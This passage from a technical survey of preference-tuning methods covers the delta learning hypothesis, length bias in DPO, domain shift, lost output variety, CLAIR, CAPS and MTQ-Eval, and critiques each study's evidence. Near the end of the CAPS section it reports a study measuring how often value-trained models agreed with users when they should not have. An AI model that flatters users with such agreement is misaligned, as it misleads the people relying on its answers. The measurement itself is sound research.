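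The gain came mainly from mathematics and coding, while instruction following fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The developers then tested whether the benefit remained after reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. A 7B model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 when DPO was added, 71.9 when reinforcement learning was added, and 74.1 when DPO was followed by reinforcement learning. These figures come from single runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps between scores. For the "Instruct" models, which answer without long reasoning, the developers combined size-labelled pairs with judge-scored ones and found that using both worked better than using either alone.

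### Replications and failures

Two studies from 2026 support the hypothesis for reasoning tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on mathematics problems. Pairs from two weak models, with s1-7B's solutions preferred to s1-3B's, worked about as well as pairs of right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse. When the researchers kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, mathematics scores hardly moved, but science and coding scores kept rising. This is a form of transfer, since the training problems were all mathematical. However, using a stronger model for the chosen responses both improves their quality and widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the experiment cannot show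 which caused the gains.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues weakens the case that correct labels matter. They took solutions by a single model and made four kinds of pair: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised the mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But they did not ensure that the chosen solution in the wrong-over-right pairs had better reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from DPO training of any kind.

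Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to prefer a small model's answers over a smaller model's on 7,473 GSM8K questions. Its average on four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3 with answers from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, to 74.7 with Qwen3 4B and 1.7B, and to 77.2 with two DeepSeek-R1 models of 7B and 1.5B. These gains came despite noisy preference labels. When the researchers checked the labels against known answers, exactly one answer was right in only about a fifth of pairs. Among such pairs from the GSM8K questions, the larger model was right about two-thirds of the time.

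The same study also tried a pair from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search for information with a simulated search engine. Tuning Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B version's text to the 3B version's lowered its score on a test of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two versions had practised on simulations of different difficulty and so had learned different habits. If so, the two models differed more in kind than in quality.

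*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. They took the prompts from an existing set of judged pairs, had several pairs of models answer them again, and ranked the new answers by model size. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the prompts had been collected, gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original judged data. With the size-ranked data it lost 0.14 points, averaged over the different pairs of models. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on answers from a single pair of models than on the judged data.

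Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models leaves a signature. If the larger model uses a certain feature of style in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$, then a rule that looks only at that feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model puts its final answer in bold 90% of the time and the smaller one 30% of the time. A rule that prefers the response with a bolded answer, and guesses when both or neither have one, is then right for 80% of pairs without assessing quality. More data from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs have the same pattern. When many models write both chosen and rejected responses, such differences partly cancel.

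To see how strong these signatures are, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K questions. For one pair of models it separated the chosen from the rejected answers perfectly, and for another it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. They did not remove the features and train again, so the evidence linking them to the poor results is indirect. As a remedy, they tried drawing the responses from nine models, ranked roughly by benchmark scores, still without a judge. This helped three of the four students (Gemma2-2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82), but all four still gained much less than they did from judged data.

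These failures show that a model pair that works for one student may not work for another. They do not invalidate the earlier results, because the students and most of the model pairs were different. Geng and colleagues also tuned more settings for each data set, including the number of pairs, and found that using a subset of the pairs usually worked slightly better than using all of them.

Curci and colleagues also recorded how often the model's implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one during training. This accuracy was about 27% higher for students trained on single-pair data than for those trained on judged data, but the single-pair students improved less on the benchmarks.

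## Side effects of preference pairs and attempts to prevent them

A preference label records which response is better, but not why. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chosen answer gives the right number of days, three paragraphs on the risk, a bulleted list of storage rules and a polite offer of more help. The rejected answer gives the wrong number in one curt sentence. The developer wants the model to learn to give the right number, but DPO lowers its loss by making the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text. A general shift toward long, bulleted and polite answers also does that.

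A single pair doesn't show which difference between the two texts led to the label. Across a data set, training reinforces any feature that tends to predict the label, whether or not it mattered to whoever assigned it. Length and formatting are especially easy to learn because they look the same on every topic, while factual errors differ from one question to the next. For example, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headings over two, and it went on to write 81 headings.

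### Longer answers

The best-documented side effect is longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, on two collections of human preferences, one on conversations with an assistant and one on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of beta produced longer answers.

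Park and colleagues then looked at the trained model's implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on responses the trained model had written. A developer who tested the model's judgement only on pairs like those in the training data would therefore have missed the bias.

Answers also grew longer early in training, nearly doubling in length within the first tenth of an epoch in one run on the conversations. The GPT-4 judge rated the model highest at that point, and further training made the answers longer but no better. The researchers suspect that the model learned length first because it was an easy feature, and never learned the subtler ones.

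Their remedy adds a penalty of $\alpha$ (alpha) per token to the goal from which DPO is derived. The same derivation then leads to a loss with one extra term:

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\,|y_c| - \alpha\,|y_r|\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The penalty has a plus sign so that length accounts for part of the preference, which leaves less for the model to learn from a long chosen response. If alpha is 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 0.5. At the start of training, this lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.474 and the pair's weight in the update from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62, which gives the pair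 about 65% more influence than one whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer.

This loss kept answers much closer to their original length without significantly changing win rates at the same beta. Among runs that produced answers of similar length, those with the penalty and a low beta had win rates nearly 20% higher on the conversations and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the comparison probably understates the benefit.

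Later work shows the problem is still open. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied the penalty to a model trained through several rounds of DPO and found that the best setting shortened its answers by only about 6%. In *BA-DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO on human preferences lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens in one with 8 billion. Park's penalty removed 77% to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, leaving both models with a slight preference for the shorter response. The right length is hard to specify because longer answers are sometimes better.

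*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports the same problem in a corporate model, where DPO raised the average answer length on one test from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers eventually switched to reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model, which produced answers averaging 1,220 tokens.

The source of the labels also matters. When Geng and colleagues replaced their model-size labels with GPT-4o's, the tuned model's answers grew by about 200 characters. Human labels carry a similar risk, since *PRISM-X* (2026) found that preference-tuned models wrote longer responses and that length predicted which responses people preferred. But its conversations ran over several turns, and people may have talked longer with models they liked.

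Penalties like the one on length work only for features that developers have identified and can count. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure toward other biases. This is a reason to build better pairs instead of correcting the loss for one feature at a time.

### Preferences in a new domain

Features that predict the label in one domain may be useless or harmful in another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how much of the benefit of preference tuning survives such a change. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B in their pretrained form, before any tuning, and used three pairs of domains:

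- Summaries of informal Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles.
- Answers to engineering questions, then answers to cooking questions.
- Safe responses to requests about cybercrime, then to requests about violence and physical harm.

In each case, the researchers had human preferences for the first domain, the source, and treated the second, the target, as if it had none. They compared SFT and five other methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of responses. KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation with a preference term and uses no reference model. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them.

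The researchers also tried machine-made labels. They had a larger teacher model answer prompts from the target domain, then marked its answers as chosen and the data set's original responses as rejected. On the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano judged each output against a human-written reference. On the question-answering task, people agreed with this judge on 62% to 80% of items, about as often as they agreed with each other.

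The table gives the percentage of Llama's summaries that the judge preferred to the human ones.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then PPO, on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 |
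| SFT, then DPO, on teacher pairs for Reddit | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| SFT, then DPO, on teacher pairs for news | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the gap between the Reddit and news scores, which is 31.8 points for DPO trained on Reddit and 3.8 for GRPO. They conclude that methods using fixed responses specialise too much in the source domain. But DPO's news score is almost the same as GRPO's and 22 points above that of SFT trained on Reddit. The gap is large because DPO did so well on Reddit, and much of what it learned there did help with news. SFT on a mixture of the two domains reached about the same news score without any preference data.

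Teacher pairs from news raised the score on news far more (78.5) than pairs from Reddit did (62.9). The same teacher produced both sets, so most of the benefit came from in-domain examples. A tenth of the news pairs worked nearly as well as all of them. However, SFT on the teacher's summaries beat DPO on the pairs, so exposure to the teacher's text can explain the gain without any learned preference. A judge biased towards machine-written prose would also favour both models over the human references.

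DPO on engineering questions barely changed Llama's win rate on cooking questions, which was 61.4% before training and 61.5% after. Training on teacher pairs about cooking raised it to 75.5%. The engineering training also changed the style of Llama's answers, which these scores did not reflect. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model trained on engineering answers explained how the vegetables absorb fat and prevent smoke and fires. When the researchers used a judge that penalised answers in the wrong style for the community, this model's win rate fell to 57.6%, while that of the model trained on cooking pairs rose to 79.0%.

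Safety training transferred poorly from human examples. The untrained Llama model gave acceptable responses to 38.4% of cybercrime prompts and 32.9% of violence prompts, according to an automatic moderation tool. After GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences, these figures rose only to 43.9% and 39.5%. With a reward model trained on teacher pairs about violence, they rose to 99.8% and 95.6%.

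SFT on the teacher's responses brought OLMo to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but adding DPO on the teacher pairs cut these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop. The drop resembles the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues attributed to likelihood displacement, though Karouzos and colleagues did not test for that cause. They also studied only one direction of transfer per task, so the results don't show whether preferences learned from news would carry over to Reddit.

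### Loss of variety

To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model summarise the same 500 texts 16 times. They converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how much the 16 differed on average, with 0 meaning no difference. SFT on Reddit gave 0.46, which fell to 0.24 with DPO on the Reddit preferences and 0.32 with ORPO. Tuning on human preferences alone can therefore make a model's output considerably more uniform.

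Teacher pairs reduced variety much more. With DPO and the other methods that use fixed responses, variety of meaning fell to 0.07 or 0.08, and variety in wording, measured on a separate scale, fell from 0.86 to 0.51. With PPO and GRPO, which were trained with the same teacher's preferences, variety of meaning stayed at 0.22 and 0.25. Both methods train on the model's own responses, which may limit how closely the model copies the teacher.

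In the published examples, the model's summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all follow one template, opening with "The article discusses" and then reporting what the author described, cited or recommended. The full template appeared in about 10% of the model's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of those by people or by the Reddit-trained model.

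A judge that reads one summary at a time cannot detect that the summaries are similar to each other, which is why the win rates stayed high. Some uniformity is desirable in news summaries, because sixteen accurate accounts of one article should agree on the facts. The loss of variety matters more in creative writing, or when a developer plans to sample many answers and keep the best.

### Changing as little as possible

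Removing unwanted differences between the two responses may prevent side effects. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for doing this, called CLAIR, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model being trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer, changing only what is needed to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the revision keeps the outline of an answer about restaurants in Paris but corrects the number of restaurants from two to three.

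The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPT-4-turbo as the reviser. For comparison, they built three other data sets on the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4-turbo judged two answers by the Llama model. Another used answers by other models that had already been judged. In the last, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which was automatically labelled as better than the Llama model's own. This last set is the most useful control, since its chosen answers also come from the stronger model but aren't limited to small changes.

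They also introduced a new loss, APO-zero:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between these two rewards, whereas APO-zero has a separate term for each. In tests on held-out pairs, it kept the chosen responses' rewards higher than DPO did.

The next table shows the average change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, across 18 checkpoints from each run. The untrained model scored 41.45.

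| Source of pairs | Shared tokens | Change with DPO | Change with APO-zero | Change in answer length with DPO (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revisions (CLAIR) | 43% | −1.68 | +2.93 | +966 |
| Judged answers by the model itself | 39% | +0.56 | +0.02 | +341 |
| Judged answers by other models | 18% | −0.74 | −1.99 | −158 |
| Fresh answers by the stronger model | 24% | −6.94 | −2.72 | +597 |

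Revised answers did much better than fresh ones with either loss, on both the first version of the benchmark and a later one. This is good evidence that irrelevant differences do harm. But revisions clearly beat ordinary judged pairs only with the new loss. With DPO, they did worse on the first version and about equally well on the later one. The widely quoted gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers chose using the benchmark itself, so the average gain of 2.93 points is the safer figure.

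CLAIR did not solve the length problem either. DPO on the revisions lengthened answers by 966 characters, nearly three times as much as DPO on the model's own judged answers. A small revision can still add words, and if most revisions do, length predicts the label just as well as before. The researchers suggest telling the reviser not to make answers longer.

Correction pairs have another weakness, because a response can be wrong for one prompt and right for another. An answer with three bullet points fails if the user asked for two, but it may otherwise be excellent. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,443 pairs that preferred a corrected answer to such a near miss. On a test of instruction following in eight languages, the model's score rose from 85.7 to 87.2 in the first turn of a conversation but fell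 from 69.5 to 66.1 in the third. Adding 282 pairs in which a new prompt asked for what the failed answer had delivered, so that the failed answer was now preferred, raised the third-turn score to 70.5.

### Filtering by score and length

Another approach is to generate many answers and keep only pairs that differ clearly in quality but little in length. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single model in every role. Qwen-2.5-7B reads a passage, such as a medical article, and writes a question based on it. It then produces 32 answers without seeing the passage. With the passage available again, it writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria and grades each answer by that rubric. The passage gives the model an advantage as a grader that it lacked when answering.

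The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected response. Huang and colleagues discard pairs with equal scores and pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words. This leaves between about 1,400 and 2,700 questions per task.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-ranked answers compensates for a mediocre judge. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own rubrics and graded the same healthcare answers, its full ranking correlated with Qwen's at only 0.34, but it agreed with Qwen on which of the two selected answers was better in 85% of pairs. Without the passage, agreement was 82%.

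After DPO on these pairs, the pretrained model improved from 26.7 to 29.6 on a sample of HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics to score medical answers, and from 42.3 to 44.3 on a creative writing test. The instruction-tuned version gained 0.8 and 2.8 points on the same tests. Both versions also got better at following instructions. As controls, the researchers continued pretraining on the same passages and tried SFT on reference answers the model had written while able to see the passage. DPO beat both controls in every comparison but one, so exposure to the material does not explain most of the gains.

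They also tested the models on ten benchmarks outside the training tasks. After healthcare training, the pretrained model's average rose from 34.7 to 37.3. More than half of this increase came from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test on which the score rose from 30.1 to 44.8. SFT on the reference answers raised that score almost as much, to 43.8, so learned judgement is an unlikely cause. The model may have become better at giving answers in the required form. The instruction-tuned model's average fell slightly, from 43.2 to 42.9. The method therefore did little harm on these benchmarks, but there is little sign of transfer to distant tasks.

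The effect of the length filter is unclear because the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, test the passage, the rubric and the form of grading but never remove the filter. The filter also caps the difference in length at 100 words without balancing how often the chosen answer is the longer one. If every chosen answer were 80 words longer than its rejected partner, all the pairs would pass, and length would still predict every label.

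### Pairs built around one written criterion

The most elaborate remedy, CAPS, starts with a reason for preferring one answer to another and builds pairs to fit it (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*). The method takes a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and has a model write questions for which the criterion should matter. Several models then produce 20 answers to each question.

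Two judges score every answer from 1 to 10. The rubric-bound judge sees the criterion and scores only how well the answer meets it, while the blind judge scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores an answer three times, and CAPS keeps the median. CAPS then applies two checks.

The first check tests whether the criterion matters for this question. CAPS splits the answers into those the rubric-bound judge scores above 7 and those it scores below 7, then compares the two groups' blind scores. The difference between their averages, divided by the typical spread within a group, must lie between 0.5 and 2. A value below 0.5 means that meeting the criterion does not noticeably improve an answer, while a value above 2 means that the distinction is probably trivial, or that the scores within each group are too uniform to give a reliable result.

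The second check applies to individual pairs. Let $\Delta_A$ be the gap between the two answers' rubric-bound scores and $\Delta_B$ the gap between their blind scores. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the attribution ratio is

$$AR = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

and must be at least 0.6. In one medical pair, the criterion requires the answer to name omega-3 fatty acids as the drug that carries no added risk of muscle disease. The chosen answer does so and the rejected one recommends fenofibrate. The rubric-bound scores are 9 and 1 and the blind scores 8 and 6, so the gaps are 8 and 2 and the ratio is 1. A pair with gaps of 2 and 5 would have a ratio of 0.4, and CAPS would discard it because something other than the criterion seems to drive the difference in quality.

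However, the ratio compares only the sizes of the gaps, so it cannot show that the criterion caused the blind judge's preference. If one answer meets the criterion much better and is also longer, the blind judge may prefer it for its length, and the ratio will still be 1. CAPS has no rule about length. In one published pair, the criterion calls for several varied ways to say thank you, and the chosen answer lists about twice as many as the rejected one.

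Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with ordinary DPO. They made separate versions for general use (20,000 pairs), medicine (2,000) and Chinese law (6,000). Their main comparison is with DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Benchmark | 8B, untuned | 8B, HelpSteer3 | 8B, CAPS | 14B, untuned | 14B, HelpSteer3 | 14B, CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
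| IFBench (instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 | 27.7 | 34.7 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaEval (general answers) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| PLawBench (law) | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| MSLR (law) | 55.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 | 65.8 |

The general version of CAPS beat HelpSteer3 on all four general tests with fewer pairs. In medicine the two were effectively equal, although CAPS used far fewer pairs. CAPS selected those 2,000 pairs from nearly 900,000 generated answers using 5.4 million calls to the judges, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

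For law, CAPS took its criteria from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese statutes, and training on them improved scores on both PLawBench and MSLR. Training on HelpSteer3 pairs raised the PLawBench score but cut the MSLR score by more than 10 points, which shows that general preferences can damage a specialised skill. This comparison somewhat favours CAPS, because the CAPS version was trained for law and the HelpSteer3 version for general use. SFT on about 10,000 legal examples from another collection lowered both scores.

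### Whether shared judges and benchmarks inflate the gains

In CAPS, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and acts as both judges, with a different prompt for each. Any bias it has toward certain kinds of answer can therefore affect both scores. Wang and colleagues had three other models redo the blind scoring on 50 pairs. The new attribution ratios correlated with the originals at 0.83 or 0.84, and between 2% and 8% of preferences reversed. So the selection does not depend heavily on one judge, but different models may share the same biases.

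Programs check the answers in IFEval and IFBench, so a judge's taste cannot inflate those gains. It could inflate the gains on AlpacaEval and Creative Writing v3, which language models grade. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and CAPS leads HelpSteer3 there by only one or two points. The much larger lead in creative writing, 15.6 points for the 8B model, needs confirmation from human readers. HealthBench and PLawBench mark answers against written criteria, much as CAPS does when it selects pairs, so training could teach a model to cover the points a grader is likely to check, which is useful but narrower than better medical or legal judgement.

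The comparison between synthetic and human data is also not just a matter of how many pairs each used. The criteria for the 20,000 general pairs came from HelpSteer3, so CAPS benefited from HelpSteer3's human labels. CAPS also used new answers, some from stronger models. In a more controlled test on IFBench, training on 6,500 CAPS pairs built from 5,000 criteria gave a score of 32.3, against 31.3 for 10,000 original pairs.

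In another control, which tested the labels, the researchers drew pairs at random from the same pool of answers. The 8B model's IFBench score still rose from 25.7 to 29.7, over 40% of the full method's gain. But its PLawBench score fell from 41.3 to 33.4, whereas the full method raised it to 47.9. Correct labels seem to matter much more for the legal test than for IFBench. These results all come from single training runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

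Using the same judge for training and testing is less of a concern with self-play, because Qwen graded the training answers and GPT-4.1-mini graded the tests that needed a judge. A program checked one of the instruction tests. The gains were also smaller, mostly between 1 and 5 points.

Even a cleanly isolated criterion can have side effects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used GRPO to train models on single written values and measured how often they agreed with users when they should not have. Training on a neutral rubric gave a rate of 37.9%. Across 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the effect varied. Rewarding "self-expression" led to more inappropriate agreement than penalising it, while rewarding "intellectual objectivity" or "clinical precision" led to less. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, but DPO pairs built around the same values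 could have similar effects if the chosen responses were also more agreeable than the rejected ones.

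## Judging text quality in 115 languages from shuffled words

The methods described so far train a model to write better answers. In *MTQ-Eval*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2025) instead trained two open models to judge text better, then tested whether they also improved at other tasks. The models were Llama 3.1 Instruct and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse, each with 8 billion parameters. They taught both models to tell intact passages from passages with a few words out of place, in 115 languages. The other tasks were classifying the sentiment of short texts and summarising news articles.

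Pokharel and Agrawal report in the paper's abstract that better judgement led to "notable improvements in downstream tasks". In the conference archive's version of the abstract, they write only that they explore whether the ability carries over, which fits the results better.

### Making worse text by swapping words

The intact text came from Belebele, a collection of short passages that people translated into 122 language variants. Pokharel and Agrawal drew 20 passages in each of 115 languages, or 2,300 in all. A script made a damaged copy of each passage by splitting it at its spaces and randomly swapping three to six words, which brought the total to 4,600 passages.

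One English passage about toxic algae contains the clause "Natural factors can intersect to produce ideal conditions". In the damaged copy, this "to" has changed places with "humans" from the next sentence. Several words in the last sentence have also changed places, but most of the passage is untouched. The researchers kept the damage small so that the copies would still resemble normal text.

Shuffling suits a project covering 115 languages because it requires no knowledge of the language. Other ways of damaging text, such as changing verb endings, require software that can find the verbs, and many of these languages have no such software.

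Pokharel and Agrawal define quality as coherence, fluency, simplicity and acceptability to a native speaker, but their method covers only part of this. Swapping words damages grammar and flow, but it doesn't produce a dull paragraph or a weak argument. They acknowledge that their damaged texts contain no deliberate factual errors or subtle problems of meaning.

The same swap does different amounts of damage in different languages. A sentence can keep its meaning after reordering if word endings show who did what to whom. Pokharel and Agrawal left out seven language variants, including Basque and Japanese, because word order matters less in them or spaces do not reliably separate words. But their results still include Chinese, Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese and Tibetan, which don't normally put spaces between words. They describe no separate method for these languages, and splitting such text at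 its spaces yields phrases or whole clauses, so the swaps probably moved those instead of single words.

### Training on a single digit

The training data consist of 4,600 verdict pairs, one for each passage. Both responses in a pair judge the same passage. The prompt lists the four aspects of quality and instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and rate the passage 1 (high) or 0 (low). For an intact passage, the chosen response gives a rating of 1 and the rejected response gives a 0. For a damaged passage, these ratings are reversed.

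In the examples in the paper's appendix, each response repeats the entire instruction and the passage before giving the rating. The chosen and rejected responses differ in only one digit.

This layout determines what DPO can teach. Let $s$ be the repeated instruction and passage, $v_c$ the right rating and $v_r$ the wrong one. The log-probability of a response is the log-probability of $s$ plus that of the rating that follows. Since $s$ is the same in both responses, it cancels when DPO subtracts one implicit reward from the other:

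$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_c \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_c \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_r \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_r \mid x, s)}\right)$$

The model is therefore trained only to choose between two digits, even though each passage in the pair is hundreds of tokens long. It is not directly trained to write the intact passages, so exposure to good text is unlikely to explain any later improvement in its own writing.

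The DPO loss can also preserve a model's bias toward one rating in languages it handles poorly. Suppose a model can't tell intact from shuffled Zulu and rates every passage 1 with a probability of 0.9. Pairs with an intact passage raise that probability, and pairs with a shuffled passage lower it. DPO measures change from the reference model, so both kinds of pair start with a weight of 0.5. Their effects cancel, and the model keeps rating nearly everything 1. SFT on the rating alone would weight each example by the probability of the wrong answer, which is 0.1 for an intact passage and 0.9 for a shuffled one. This would move the model toward an even split, though its ratings would still be no better than chance.

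Where a model can tell the texts apart, DPO on such pairs is close to ordinary training on labels. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they paired the right label with the wrong one. In one run each, DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy and SFT alone reached 89.87%. They attribute the similarity to the fact that the pairs contain almost the same information as the labels.

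The loss that Pokharel and Agrawal print in their paper differs from the one above. It simplifies to

$$L = -\log \sigma(p_c - p_r)$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response. This formula has no reference model and no beta, and it uses probabilities where DPO uses their logarithms. Taken literally, it would teach the model almost nothing. The probability of a response hundreds of tokens long is usually close to zero, so the difference would be close to zero as well and the loss would stay near 0.693 whatever the rating. The models did change, so the formula is probably a loose description of standard DPO. The researchers also describe the two responses in their formula as texts of high and low quality, which would make this a text pair, but the examples in the appendix are clearly verdict pairs.

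Pokharel and Agrawal trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They ran one epoch with a batch size of two and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and do not report a value for beta. In the tests, the models gave their rating immediately after the prompt, without first repeating the passage, so the distinction they had learned had to carry over to a different layout.

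### Better ratings, mostly in well-resourced languages

To score the ratings, Pokharel and Agrawal used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely yes-or-no answers match the truth. Count a rating of 1 as positive. $TP$ is then the number of intact passages rated 1, $TN$ the number of shuffled passages rated 0, $FP$ the number of shuffled passages rated 1 and $FN$ the number of intact passages rated 0. The coefficient is

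$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A judge that is always right scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. If a judge gives the same answer every time, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is 0 by convention.

Suppose a model sees 100 intact and 100 shuffled passages and rates 72 of the intact ones and 48 of the shuffled ones as 1. The numerator is 72 × 52 − 48 × 28, or 2,400, and the denominator is about 9,798, so the coefficient is 0.24. Accuracy is 62%. On balanced data like these, accuracy can exceed 50% by at most half the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.24 cannot correspond to an accuracy above 62%.

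The main test used 20 intact and 20 shuffled passages per language, drawn separately from the training passages.

| Matthews correlation | All 115 languages | Low-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Llama, SFT | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Aya, untrained | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Aya, SFT | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.43 |
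| Aya, DPO | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

With 4,600 test passages, chance would typically shift an overall score by only 0.01 or 0.02, so DPO did make both models better at spotting shuffled words. The gain is large for Aya in high-resource languages and modest elsewhere, except that Aya's score fell from 0.12 to 0.07 in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language tools. A drop of that size could be due to chance.

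Belebele contains the same passages in every language, so a test passage in one language may have been a training passage in another. This is unlikely to have inflated the scores much, because training included each passage both intact (rated 1) and shuffled (rated 0), so recognising a passage would not reveal its rating.

SFT on Aya gave a coefficient of −0.43, which means that the model could tell the two kinds of passage apart but tended to give the opposite rating. Reversing its answers would give 0.43, close to DPO's 0.50 and well above the untrained model's 0.19. Training on correct ratings shouldn't teach a model to reverse them, so an error in the labels or in reading the answers is a plausible cause. Pokharel and Agrawal take the result as evidence that preference training is more robust, but until someone repeats the run, it is weak evidence on whether DPO is better than SFT for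 this task.

Spotting shuffled words is easy in a language that a model knows well, but spotting subtler errors is much harder. After DPO, Aya made about one mistake on the 40 English passages. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences that test points of grammar specific to one language, such as a Finnish sentence with the wrong ending on the word for Thailand. They tested more than 50 models on 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error. The best model had a Matthews correlation of 0.36, and the usual mistake was to accept a bad sentence. The linguists chose sentences that had fooled other models, so these scores understate how well models judge ordinary text. They still suggest that success with shuffled words is weak evidence of finer judgement.

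### Languages in which the judge gives one answer

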